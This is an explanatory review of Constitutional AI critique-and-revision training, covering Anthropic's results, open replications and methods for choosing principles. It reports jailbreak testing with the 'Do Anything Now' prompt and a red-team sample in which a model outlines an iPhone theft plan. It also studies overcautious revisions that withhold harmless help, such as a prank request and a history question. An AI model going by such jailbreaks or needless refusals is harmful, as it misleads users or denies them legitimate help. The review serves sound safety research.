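| 2 | The response is "perfect" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 42 |
| 3 | It should mention illegality and use stronger terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | 54 |
| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | No | Only by calling it wrong | Yes | 51 |

Round 1 removes all the harm and adds the one practical suggestion, to try assistance programs or food banks. That suggestion remains almost word for word in the final revision. Most later changes are to tone or phrasing, and all three later revisions are longer than the first.

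In round 2, the model rewrites an answer it has just approved. It replaces "against the law" with "illegal" and adds that the food banks could help with the cost of groceries. It had no instruction to make either change. At a temperature of 1, some rewording is likely whenever the model writes the answer out again.

In round 3, the model adds that theft harms other people and the thief, and ends with "Please do not commit a crime." In response to the fourth critique, the model deletes that plea and the statement that theft is illegal, and ends by recommending ethical and respectful behavior. For an adult thinking about shoplifting, this is arguably the weakest of the four revisions, because it leaves out the legal risk, which might have deterred them.

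If the script had drawn the same two pairs in the opposite order, the answer would probably have ended up stern instead of gentle. The model has no record of the instructions in earlier pairs, so it can undo a change it made one round before. The standard changes with every draw, so more rounds don't bring the answer closer to a fixed one.

This is one sample, and Bai and colleagues say the later revisions generally made only minor improvements. But if Anthropic had trained only on final revisions, the only answer to each of about 11,400 prompts would have been one revised under the instruction to make it more suitable for children. Training on every round dilutes this effect because the data also includes each answer's earlier revisions.

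### More principles, similar scores

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles in the constitution and scored the revisions for harmlessness. Larger sets did not score higher, which is unsurprising given how much the sixteen pairs overlap. The pair from the wifi example alone covers seven kinds of fault, and most red-team prompts lead to at least one of them. The test also provides little evidence about whether a well-chosen principle beats a badly chosen one, because the script drew principles at random whatever the size of the set.

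Bai and colleagues contradict themselves about the other expected benefit, that more principles make the revisions more diverse. They write in the plot's caption that they "have found" this, but in the main text they only expect it and say that they did not study it quantitatively. The weaker claim is safer to rely on.

Anthropic wanted varied responses for the reinforcement learning stage, because a model that always gives the same refusal has few different answers to try. A developer who stops after supervised fine-tuning has much less reason to want four versions of the same advice.

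The reinforcement learning stage offers slightly better support for having many principles. Bai and colleagues reported that the preference model was "notably more robust" when it was trained on judgements made using sixteen principles instead of one. This was an impression, not a measurement, and it concerns judging responses rather than rewriting them.

### Whether the critique is worth writing

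In the remaining test, Bai and colleagues compared critiqued revisions with direct ones. They had models of different sizes produce both kinds and scored them all with the same harmlessness preference model. Critiqued revisions generally scored higher for small models, but the two kinds scored about the same for large models.

The paper describes the effect of critiques differently in different places. According to the main text, critiques made no noticeable difference for large models, while according to the caption, they were "always slightly better". The list of contributions at the start credits critiques with improving harmlessness but doesn't mention by how much. The first two descriptions may both be true, since a gap can be tiny and consistent. But Anthropic's own caution about calibration matters most for results like this one, a tiny gap between two sets of high-scoring revisions.

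A plausible explanation for the difference is that finding a fault and fixing it in one step is hard for a small model, and a written critique splits the job in two. A large model may identify shoplifting advice as harmful without writing that down first. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Anthropic kept the critiques in its main pipeline anyway, because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms. The grocery sample gives some support to the transparency argument, since the fourth critique shows why the next revision no longer says that theft is illegal. However, a log of which pair of critique and revision prompts the script drew in each round would show much the same thing and take almost no compute.

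A critique is also useful as an explanation only if it influenced the revision. Large models revised about as well without critiques, and their revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses even when the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Both findings suggest the critique often isn't the reason for the improvement. A critique can still do some damage, though. The one in round 3 called for stronger terms unnecessarily, and the model acted on it.

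The argument that critiques help with subtle harms is more promising. Before building the pipeline, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two responses in 438 comparisons. They had written about half of these to be harder, with a focus on subtle harms. Larger models did significantly better when they reasoned step by step before choosing, even though written critiques barely improved their revisions. One possible reason for the difference is that most red-team prompts produce blatant harm, which a large model can remove with or without a critique. To find out whether critiques catch subtler problems, a developer would have to compare revisions made with and without them on prompts where the harm is easy to miss.

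The critiques may have these benefits, but they made up half of the text the model generated after its first answers. Without them, Anthropic could have revised twice as many prompts with the same number of generations. For a large model and openly harmful requests, direct revision looks like the better default. The case for critiques is stronger when the model is small, or in a trial run on a few hundred prompts, where a person can read them to see how the model interprets its instructions.

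## Two open replications and the faults they found in revised text

In February 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published a recipe for running Anthropic's loop on a model that anyone could download. Its team chose Mistral 7B Instruct, which followed instructions well and had few guardrails, to stand in for the helpful-only model. Mistral 7B Instruct was about a seventh the size of Anthropic's largest model. The team took its red-team prompts and principles from material Anthropic had released.

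The principles were not enough. Mistral could still open a revision with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response" or "based on the messages above". This is polite in a chat where someone has just asked for a rewrite, but it is a fault in training data because the user in the finished example never saw the original response. For example, a user asks how to steal a phone, and the assistant replies by presenting a revised response.

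### The boss-prank demonstration

Anthropic had used demonstrations to stop its model from confusing critiques with revisions, and Hugging Face used them to prevent stray openings. The Hugging Face team wrote new demonstrations because Mistral was so different from Anthropic's model. In one, a person asks for ideas to prank their boss. The assistant offers ten, most of which are ways to impersonate the boss or fake something in the boss's name. The last is an email asking clients or colleagues to send money to a fake account.

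The critique request is Anthropic's pair 4, which asks about harm in the human's messages as well as in the response. The critique makes ten points, and the last five are about the human. Four of those fault the human for asking for fakes, such as fake documents, meetings and social media accounts. The human hadn't asked for any of these, and they were all the assistant's ideas.

The revision is two sentences long and begins with the answer, so it does teach the model to skip the preamble. But it then warns against fake emails, fake meetings and fake accounts. Once the script has discarded the draft, a user who only wanted a prank gets a warning about forgery. This is a subtler version of the stray opening, since the revision still responds to the discarded draft, and a filter for stock phrases would miss it. The revision also doesn't suggest any of the many harmless pranks available. A demonstration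 meant to fix the format may therefore teach the model to withhold help.

Hugging Face did not report how often stray openings appeared with and without demonstrations. In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) still found them when using machine translations of Hugging Face's demonstrations. Bevan ran the loop in eight languages on a version of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, that another developer had altered to stop it from refusing. Filters that matched known phrases could not catch all the stray openings because the wording varied too much. A fluent Hindi speaker confirmed that the problem affected the Hindi revisions too.

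Bevan also made a dataset of direct revisions, which seemed to contain far fewer stray openings than the critiqued ones. GPT-4o judged the trained models on 600 held-out red-team prompts. A baseline model without safety data gave harmful answers to 31% of them. The model trained on critiqued revisions did so for 25%, and the model trained on direct revisions for 14%. This is the opposite of Anthropic's finding that critiques helped its small models.

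Bevan suspects that the poorer quality of the critiqued data explains the reversal. If so, a fault that looks cosmetic can make a model much less safe. But the experiment can't separate the effect of stray text from any other effect of the critiques. Bevan also did not measure helpfulness, so the safest model may have been the least useful.

### What Hugging Face's training achieved

Hugging Face used half of its roughly 42,600 examples for supervised fine-tuning and turned the other half into preference pairs for DPO. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on the revisions and all of UltraChat, a large set of helpful conversations.

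Adding 15% of the revision data raised the model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. Hugging Face says that 15% was about 32,000 examples, but this is more than the whole half contained, so it probably meant 3,200. A gain of 0.13 on a ten-point scale is small, and the team gave no margin of error, but the steady rise across several mixtures makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance.

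The team thinks the new model became more helpful because it picked up some skill from imitating Mistral 7B Instruct, the already strong chat model that wrote the revisions. The result therefore doesn't show that safety data makes models more helpful, and a developer whose revisions come from a weaker model shouldn't expect the same gain.

The team tested safety with ten red-team prompts kept out of training, including one about hacking into someone's wifi. It also tried them with a system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful answers, and with "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a jailbreak that tells a model to play a character without rules. The table gives the number of safe answers out of ten. The last two rows are for a humorous variant of the recipe.

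| Model | Prompt alone | With safety prompt | With DAN | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without revisions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard revisions, fine-tuning only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Standard revisions, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Humorous revisions, fine-tuning only | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Humorous revisions, fine-tuning and DPO | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The revisions almost certainly helped, since the models trained on them beat the baseline in every column, but how much they helped is much less certain. With only ten test prompts, a model that fails on a quarter of such prompts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so they were probably easier than a new kind of attack. The team called this a "vibes based evaluation" and did not describe how it graded the answers. The test also included no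 harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored ten.

DPO made no difference to the scores with standard revisions, even under the jailbreak, where there was room to improve. This thin evidence suggests that most of the improvement came from imitating the revised text.

### Refusing with a joke

Grok, an xAI chatbot known for snark, inspired Hugging Face's humorous variant. The team kept the critique requests from pairs 5 and 15 but rewrote the revision requests. In pair 5, they replaced the instruction to remove insensitive content with one to "sarcastically call out" the insensitivity. In pair 15, they instructed the model to refuse, "with a bit of humor", to help with criminal plans.

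The style of the revisions changed completely. When the prompt asks how to embezzle money, the revision begins "Whoa, there, partner!" and then warns of fines and imprisonment. A few words in the revision request apparently caused this change across the whole dataset, but the demonstrations also changed and may have contributed.

In one of those demonstrations, a person complains about people on welfare and the assistant gives a considerate answer. The revision replaces it with a speech that opens "Oh honey, are you under a lot of stress?" The original answer wasn't insensitive, so the sarcasm is directed at the user. The training data contains worse examples. In one, the prompt is just "Hispanic Word of the Day", and in the revision the assistant calls the user a "language bot" who doesn't know what being Hispanic means.

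The sarcastic version of pair 5 also no longer requires the model to remove anything, so the model can mock a request while granting it. Asked whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, the assistant in one revision insults the person's intelligence, recommends night because fewer people are around, and then suggests finding a legal way to make money. Hugging Face does not say which pair produced this reply. If it was pair 5, the model had no instruction to withhold the answer, but if it was pair 15, the model followed the instruction to use humor and neglected the one to reject the request.

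That reply sounds like a refusal and contains a warning, so a quick reader or a simple filter could easily accept it. A developer who wants refusals in a particular style would do better to keep the instruction to remove harmful content and add the style requirements to it.

The humorous models did at least as well as the standard ones under the jailbreak, but ten prompts are far too few to show that sarcasm makes a model harder to manipulate. Hugging Face found the DPO version "a bit too over-trained and snarky" and recommended the version trained with fine-tuning only.

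### Zhang's model that could not stop saying goodbye

In April 2025, Zhang published a replication with Llama 3-8B, which is nearly the same size as Mistral 7B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions with a dataset of GPT-4 answers. The model then answered about 11,000 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, and critiqued and revised each answer once, using a randomly drawn principle. Zhang used about 10,000 of the results for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the fine-tuned model answered each prompt twice and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer, which produced about 5,000 training pairs.

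The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 71% to 42%. This is a large improvement, but the final model still gave harmful answers to about two in five requests. The MT-Bench average fell from 6.05 to 5.46.

An example from the paper shows how a revision can make an answer less helpful without making anyone safer. The prompt is a question about which bank robbers over the years were most effective and got away with it, and the model starts a list with John Dillinger. Its critique, written under pair 6, identifies nothing offensive in the answer but criticizes the admiration in the question. The revision replaces the history with remarks on the severity of crime. The fine-tuned model later answered the same prompt twice. In one answer it declined, saying that the question would need an immense amount of research, and GPT-4o preferred that answer. Both stages therefore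 trained the model to avoid a history question that it could have answered safely.

Zhang suggests that the MT-Bench score fell because the model may decline some toxic questions. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since none of the benchmark's categories concerns safety. Most of the drop came on the follow-up question in each conversation, which suggests another explanation. The average there fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 on the first question.

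The final model's repeated closing sentences may account for part of that drop. It would thank the user, offer more help and wish them a great day, then repeat this in slightly different words. Such repetition at the end of a first answer would clutter the conversation before the second question. Zhang did not test whether the repetition lowered the follow-up scores.

Zhang concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from the emojis in the revisions and had extended the repetition to whole sentences. The evidence is that the model's fault resembled one in the data. Zhang did not count the affected revisions or report whether the repetition had started before DPO. The faults also differ, since the model repeated polite sentences as well as emojis.

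Other causes are possible. Zhang describes fine-tuning on the revisions alone, whereas Anthropic and Hugging Face both mixed in ordinary helpful answers. A model can also run on because its training text doesn't clearly mark where an answer ends.

Zhang also blamed the model's size, arguing that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was robust enough to avoid the breakdown and that a model's ability to learn from its own revisions emerges with scale. But Hugging Face trained a slightly smaller model than Zhang's and reported no such breakdown. Its revisions came from a well-trained chat model, its prompt included demonstrations, and its training mix included plenty of helpful conversations. The two projects differed in too many ways to settle whether size contributed, but an 8-billion-parameter model is evidently not too small to learn from revised text.

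### A prompt for cleaning revisions

The first paper had proposed cleaning the revisions with a stronger model. Zhang did this in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford course report. The report dates from about June 2026, since *carolinezx/llama-8b-sft-preferred-cleaned* (2026), a catalog entry for one of the resulting models, gives 9 June as its publication date.

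The cleaner was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. Its prompt described it as a text-cleanup tool and allowed five kinds of edit:

- reduce repeated sentences and closing pleasantries to one occurrence
- remove piles of generic sign-offs
- strip out emojis, emoticons and stray non-English characters
- delete a final fragment if the text broke off in the middle of a sentence
- repair the spacing and punctuation that these edits disturb

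The prompt also barred the cleaner from answering the user, continuing the conversation, or adding facts or caveats. The cleaner had to return clean text unchanged. Above all, it had to keep any refusal equally strong and never make a response more or less compliant with the user's request.

That last rule matters because the cleaner is a chat model with safety training, so it may turn a half-hearted refusal into a full one or soften a blunt one. The developer would then be training on GPT-4o-mini's safety standards instead of the constitution's. The danger is greater with preference pairs. If the cleaner made one of two answers firmer, the judge might choose that answer because of the edit, and DPO would reinforce a difference that the original model never produced.

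However, the cleaner may not follow a rule in its prompt, and Zhang reports no check that it did. A developer could have a separate model label a sample of answers as refusing or complying, before and after cleaning, and look at the ones whose label changed.

Some of the edits also need adapting. None of them covers an opening such as "sure, here is a revised response", so the prompt would probably not fix Hugging Face's original problem. The rule against non-English characters would ruin Bevan's Hindi and Arabic revisions. Deleting a broken final sentence can change the meaning of a response if that sentence contained the assistant's refusal.

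Zhang cleaned the text in two passes, which together covered about 22,000 responses. The first pass covered the revisions for supervised fine-tuning, and the second covered the pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model wrote for DPO. Cleaning twice makes sense because a model trained on clean text can still repeat itself, and those repetitions would otherwise end up in the DPO data.

Training then went smoothly. During fine-tuning, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, fell from about 2.06 to 1.73. By the end of DPO, the model favored the chosen answer in 67.6% of pairs, up from 31.6% early on. These numbers measure how the model rates existing text, but the first model's fault appeared when it wrote its own, so they can't establish Zhang's claim that both stages were "collapse-free". Zhang reports that the new curves match the healthy part of the collapsed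 model's curves.

The report gives no scores for safety or helpfulness on new prompts, and none for repetition. Zhang prepared the tests but left running them as the next step. Even good scores would have left some doubt about the cause, because the second project also used nearly twice as many preference pairs. Zhang had planned to compare four ways of filtering the data, including no filter at all, which would have tested the emoji explanation directly.

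One of the unused tests is still worth borrowing. It measures repetition by counting $n$-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

A text that never repeats a sequence scores 0, and one that keeps repeating the same sequence scores close to 1. The calculation takes almost no time and needs no judge model, so a developer can run it on every revision before training and read the highest-scoring ones by hand.

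### Demonstrations, wording and cleaning

Demonstrations and cleaning suit different faults. A stray opening happens because the model is producing the wrong kind of text, and an example can correct that before generation starts. A string of forty emojis is more likely a failure of generation, which no example reliably prevents, so it makes sense to remove it afterwards. Cleaning requires an extra generation for every response, and it can only remove text, so it can't add the harmless prank that a bad demonstration led the model to leave out.

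Neither demonstrations nor cleaning seems necessary for removing the harm itself. The 2026 paper *Statutory AI* ran four rounds of Anthropic's method without demonstrations or fine-tuning, and the share of harmful outputs fell by at least 42 percentage points according to both of its AI judges. Demonstrations and cleaning matter mainly when the revised text becomes training data.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the fault in the revision request. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used the same version of Mistral 7B Instruct as Hugging Face, with a revision prompt that included the sentence "Do not reference the initial answer directly." The prompt ends with the label "Revised answer:", so the natural continuation is the answer itself. If the model follows the instruction, it also prevents the boss-prank fault, where the revision objects to ideas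 from the discarded draft. Bell and colleagues did not report how many stray references remained, but the extra sentence is easy to add.

In their request, they also told the model to refuse anything unsafe, whatever the principle, but this didn't make up for a poor constitution. When they trained a model on principles mostly about clear, detailed and engaging answers, 37% of its responses in a qualitative comparison contained harmful or violent suggestions. The figure was 11% with a constitution that also covered ethics and harmful information.

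A developer can also change the output format. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* gives each part of the output its own pair of tags, so a program can keep the final response and drop the critique. If the model uses the tags correctly, this reliably separates the revision from any commentary outside them, but a stray opening remark inside them would remain.

The most expensive remedy is to have a much larger model write the revisions. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained Mistral 7B on revisions from Hermes 3, a 405-billion-parameter model. The models they trained with constitutions tended to become safer on standard tests. They chose Hermes 3 because it had little safety training, whereas a model with more might have revised according to that training instead of the constitution. They did not compare its revisions with ones Mistral 7B had written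 for itself, so the benefit of using the larger model remains unmeasured.

No one has yet compared these remedies on the same prompts. A developer could do so with little compute by generating a few hundred revisions with each, then counting the stray openings, repeated passages and references to a missing draft. It makes sense to start with the wording and the output format, because changing them adds little compute to each generation. The developer could then use the remaining faults to decide whether to write better demonstrations or add a cleaning pass.

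## Choosing the principle for each response

A participant in an AI alignment course documented what can happen when Anthropic's random draw picks an irrelevant principle. When asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, Mistral 7B Instruct condemned theft but then gave a plan: check for cameras, distract the staff, hide the phone and leave quickly. The participant then applied pair 14, which is about misogyny.

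The model found no misogyny. It had to argue for a misogynistic reading anyway, so it suggested that "distraction" might imply using a woman as one, and called this reading far-fetched. Its revision began by promising an answer free of gender bias, then gave the same plan for stealing the phone. It kept the original's closing advice to save up for a phone but dropped the opening condemnation of theft. The model had followed both instructions, yet the script would store this revision as a good answer to a question about theft.

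### How often a random draw misses

Six of Anthropic's sixteen pairs mention illegal activity (pairs 1, 2, 7, 10, 15 and 16). One random draw misses all six 62.5% of the time. Over four independent draws, the chance of missing them every time is much lower:

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.15$$

Extra rounds therefore partly make up for random choice, because each one is another chance to draw a relevant principle. If the script never repeated a pair for the same prompt, the figure would fall to about 11.5%.

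Training on the revisions from every round, as Anthropic did, loses some of this benefit because early revisions that still contain the harm stay in the dataset. If only those six pairs could remove theft advice, about 35% of all revisions of theft answers would still contain it, compared with 15% of final revisions.

These figures are a worst case, since a general principle that doesn't mention crime can still lead the model to remove the harm. Pairs 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 tell the model to remove harmful content of any kind, and pair 11 refers to moral standards. That leaves four pairs (5, 8, 13 and 14) that mention neither crime nor harm in general. A single draw picks one of these 25% of the time, and all four draws pick from them 0.4% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, so a random draw evidently failed much less than 62.5%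 of the time with their larger model.

A developer can also guarantee coverage without any selection method by using a broad pair, such as 16, in the first round for every response and drawing at random after that. Every answer about theft would then be revised under at least one instruction to remove illegal content.

### Matching principles to the response

The course participant tried to choose a relevant principle for each response. They first reduced the 16 pairs to 13 keywords, such as "harmful", "illegal" and "age-inappropriate", and noted which keywords each pair covered. The helpful-only model then listed up to three keywords that applied to each response, or answered "none". It listed "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal" for the phone answer.

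The script used those labels to give each pair $p$ its odds of selection:

$$\text{odds}(p) = |C_p| \cdot \ln\frac{13}{|M_p|} \cdot \max_{a \in C_p} \ln\frac{16}{n_a}$$

Here $M_p$ is the set of keywords that the pair covers, $C_p$ is the set of those that also appear among the response's labels, and $n_a$ is the number of pairs that cover keyword $a$. The odds rise with the number of shared keywords. The first logarithm favors pairs with few keywords, which would otherwise be drawn less often than pairs with long lists. The second favors pairs that match a rare keyword. The script then turned the odds into probabilities and drew a pair at random, so pairs that better matched the response's labels were more likely to be chosen.

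Pair 3, for example, covers "harmful", "unethical" and "socially biased", and shares the first two with the phone answer. Eight pairs cover "harmful" and five cover "unethical", so the rarer keyword sets the last term:

$$\text{odds}(3) = 2 \cdot \ln\tfrac{13}{3} \cdot \ln\tfrac{16}{5} \approx 2 \times 1.466 \times 1.163 \approx 3.4$$

The misogyny pair shares no keyword with the phone answer, so its odds are zero and the original failure can't happen. But the formula tends to favor broad principles, which are not always the best match. Pair 15 is the only one that mentions theft, but it shares only "illegal" with the labels, which limits its odds to about 2.5. The script is more likely to draw pair 3, which doesn't mention crime. Pair 16, which covers "harmful", "unethical", "dangerous" and "illegal", has odds of about 4.1.

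### What matching achieved

The model answered "none" for about 60% of the responses. The participant discarded these in the matched variant, but kept them in the mixed variant and drew their principles at random. In a third variant, the participant drew every principle at random, as Anthropic had. The participant started with 3,000 red-team prompts for supervised fine-tuning and another 3,000 for DPO, and added 800 helpful examples at each stage.

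GPT-4o graded the models on MT-Bench. For safety, the participant used Hugging Face's ten test prompts and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the number of safe answers out of ten.

| Model | MT-Bench | Prompt alone | With safety prompt | With DAN | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, unchanged | 6.62 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Random, fine-tuning only | 5.58 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
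| Matched, fine-tuning only | 5.35 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Mixed, fine-tuning only | 5.74 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Random, fine-tuning and DPO | 6.01 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched, fine-tuning and DPO | 5.81 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Mixed, fine-tuning and DPO | 6.15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The matched variant was the least helpful of the three and by far the easiest to jailbreak. The jailbreak result is hard to dismiss as chance, even with only ten prompts. After DPO, the matched and random models differed on six prompts under DAN, and the matched model was the unsafe one every time. If the two were equally vulnerable, a split this one-sided would happen only about 3% of the time.

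However, this doesn't show that matching is harmful, because discarding 60% of the responses left the matched variant with about 1,200 revisions per stage instead of 3,000. The participant suspected that this loss of data explained the poor results. The discarded responses may also have been useful, because Mistral 7B Instruct already refused some red-team prompts, and a sound refusal should be labeled "none".

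Comparing the mixed and random variants is fairer because they used the same amount of data and differed only in how the script chose principles for the labeled 40%. The mixed variant scored about 0.15 higher on MT-Bench at both stages, but that gain is too small to mean much with only one training run each. Their safety scores were almost identical, but the random variant was already safe on nearly every prompt, so matching had little room to improve on it. A better test would draw principles at random for the same 1,200 labeled responses and use harder prompts.

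### Random and selected rules for preference labels

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, ran a larger comparison on a related task, judging which of two responses is safer. They wrote 100 safety rules and had Llama 3 70B rate pairs of responses against some or all of the rules. They averaged the ratings to label the better response in each pair, trained a reward model on 1,000 labeled pairs, and tested it on 740 safety comparisons.

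Their selector favored rules that were relevant to the prompt and separated the two responses most clearly. It scored rule $i$ as

$$|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ is a response's rating under the rule, $\text{sim}(x, u_i)$ measures how similar the prompt is to the text of the rule, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that similarity. Computing this directly means rating both responses by all 100 rules, so Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict the top five.

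| How the rules were chosen | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|
| Five at random for each pair | 93.3 |
| The same five for every pair | 92.9 |
| All 100 | 93.9 |
| Five chosen by GPT-4 for each pair | 92.8 |
| Five chosen by the trained selector | 95.1 |

The trained selector did best, but asking GPT-4 to choose the relevant principles worked slightly worse than choosing them at random. The selector's advantage came mostly from one set of 136 questions that a model should refuse, where it scored 91.2% against 79.9% for random principles. On harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, it scored 93.2% against 95.4% for random principles. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a stronger preference for refusals.

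Choosing principles at random probably does more harm in rewriting than in judging. When a judge averages scores across five rules, an irrelevant rule tends to have little effect because both responses score about equally on it. In Anthropic's loop, the model receives only the drawn principle each round. The selector also can't be used for rewriting as it is, because it needs two responses to compare and there is only one first draft.

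### Fewer principles

A developer could instead improve the constitution, so that a randomly drawn principle is more likely to be useful. Anthropic found that adding principles did not raise harmlessness scores. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a constitution could be shortened without losing its effect, cutting 58 Anthropic principles to 15.

To choose the 15, the researchers had Llama 3 8B apply each principle to 300 conversations, picking the better of two responses each time. Principles that often led to the same picks probably overlapped. The researchers represented these relationships as a graph, removed redundant principles, and kept those that were well connected and stayed in the same group across repeated analyses of resampled data. The method needs no human labels or training run, so a developer could use it to find near-duplicates like Anthropic's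 pairs 1 and 16.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then used each constitution to label 11,230 conversations and trained a version of Llama 3 8B on the preferred responses.

| Test | Untrained baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

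The smaller constitution did about as well or better, and scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. But Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on 15 randomly chosen principles, so the benefit may have come from having fewer principles rather than from how they chose them. With 15 principles instead of 58, each would be used to label about 750 conversations instead of about 190.

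Their results on wording are harder to use. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", made the odds of the judge's pick matching a human's 27% higher. But the trained models mostly followed negative principles better, which would suit the many revision requests that only ask for something to be removed. The pattern had exceptions, including the lowest-scoring principle, which was negative.

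The judge was also weak, matching human preferences only 57.8% of the time across 185 candidate principles, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaged over all 58 principles, it preferred the untrained baseline to both trained models, although both did better on the safety tests. The safety scores are therefore more convincing evidence than the judge's preferences. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that their method only selects between existing responses and doesn't revise them.

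### Specific and general principles

A sufficiently general principle is relevant to every harmful response, which would make selection unnecessary. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), using principles that roughly amount to "do what's best for humanity". They describe this as a single principle, but they drew at random from nine versions of it.

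They compared these general principles with specific ones on five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. In the cleanest comparison, two preference models were trained on the same questions and response pairs, and only the principles behind the labels differed. The general principles worked nearly as well for some traits. They did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless response only about 60% of the time. That trait has no obvious connection to the good of humanity, so a model may need a specific instruction to recognize it as a fault.

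General principles did surprisingly well on ordinary harm. A preference model trained on them, with a broader set of questions, identified harmful responses better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues also used general principles to train an assistant, and crowdworkers judged it nearly as harmless as one trained with Anthropic's original principles for comparing responses. They had to include human helpfulness labels, because without them the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

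A developer with a small model should be careful about copying this. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of several sizes, and even the smaller ones became fairly good at recognizing ordinary harm. But a 175-billion-parameter model had written all the labels, so the small models never had to work out for themselves what is good for humanity, as the model writing the revision must in a critique-and-revision loop. Their study left out the rewriting stage, so it can't show how well even a large model would manage it.

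Specific principles also leave less for the model to interpret. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, follows Kundu and colleagues in warning that a model will fill in the meaning of a general principle from its training data. It may then favor the perspectives most common there, and a developer may struggle to see this before releasing the model.

### Writing a principle for each prompt

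*SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) makes that interpretation explicit by having a model write new principles for every prompt. A second model scores the principles from 1 to 5 and gives feedback, and the first model revises them until they score at least 4 or it has made four attempts. The first model then uses those principles to answer the prompt, and the two models improve the answer in the same way.

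One of their tests suggests that an irrelevant principle can be worse than none. The models had to help people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit see their situation differently. GPT-4o-mini scored 7.90 out of 10 with a plain prompt and 8.00 with principles written for each post, but 2.13 with one generic principle drawn at random from six. Llama 3.1 70B dropped less, from 8.17 with tailored principles to 6.47 with a generic one. The test used only 30 posts, and the score measured agreement with principles that psychologists had written for this task. The results are therefore weak evidence about harmlessness, but they do show that an unsuitable principle can pull a model away from its task.

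Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on answers written with tailored principles, using two sets of prompts. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, these models won all twelve comparisons against models trained on answers written with the six generic principles, by about 2.6 percentage points on average. Some of that gain may come from the extra rounds of feedback. The training also lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's score, from 66.1% to 58.0% at best.

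When a model writes its own principle for harmlessness rewriting, the main risk is that the prompt influences the principle. A helpful-only model that reads a request for shoplifting tips might write a principle calling for clear, practical steps, and then revise its answer to match. A fixed constitution doesn't change with the request. A developer who wants tailored principles could have the model adapt a fixed rule to the prompt instead of writing one from scratch.

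*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) presents a method for finding principles that help a model move towards responses people prefer. The method trains the model to use these principles when it revises, and groups them into a constitution that people can read. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 0.3 on MT-Bench. The reported gains are in helpfulness and following instructions, so they don't show whether principles found this way would also remove harm.

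### Checking every principle

A model can also check a response against the whole constitution before revising it. In *Reflect*, the model rates its own response from 1 to 5 on every principle and revises only if any rating is below 3. When a user asked where to buy a gun for protection, the model gave its answer a 2 for considering all perspectives and at least a 3 on every other principle. The revision kept the practical information and added a passage on differing attitudes to guns.

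One round of this process, with a constitution of twelve principles, reduced the share of principle violations from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mistral 7B improved only from 4.0% to 2.9%. Many of these violations were unrelated to harm because the researchers included unusual principles, such as adding a historical parallel from outside the West. For GPT-4.1-mini, the process used about five times as many tokens as a single answer. It also can't fix a fault that the model fails to detect in its own response.

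The revisions also worked as training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of them raised its average rating from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, with no constitution in the prompt. DPO on a similar number of pairs raised it only to 1.70. There was no comparison with revisions made under randomly drawn principles, so the gain may come from revision in general rather than from how the principles were chosen.

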